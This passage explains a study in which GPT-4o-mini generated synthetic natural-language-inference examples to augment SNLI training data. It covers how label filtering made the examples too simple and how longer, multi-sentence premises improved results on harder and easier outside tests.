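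Another approach was to have GPT-4o-mini write new examples. In the simplest version, each example had a one-sentence premise and a hypothesis, and the examples covered a range of subjects. Replacing part of the SNLI data with synthetic examples substantially improved accuracy on the easier outside tests, where selecting hard SNLI pairs had done little. SNLI is built from image captions, so a wider range of subjects may have helped more on these tests than greater difficulty.

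However, the synthetic examples were often too simple. One reason may be that, to improve the labels, the researchers had the model label each example eight times and kept only those on which all eight answers agreed. This removes doubtful labels, but it also removes the examples the model is unsure about, which were the most useful to select from SNLI.

Stacey and colleagues then asked for four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise. Training on these more complex examples improved GPT-4o-mini on both the harder and the easier outside tests. The examples were more demanding because of how the model wrote them, and at least 85% of the training set was still ordinary SNLI data.
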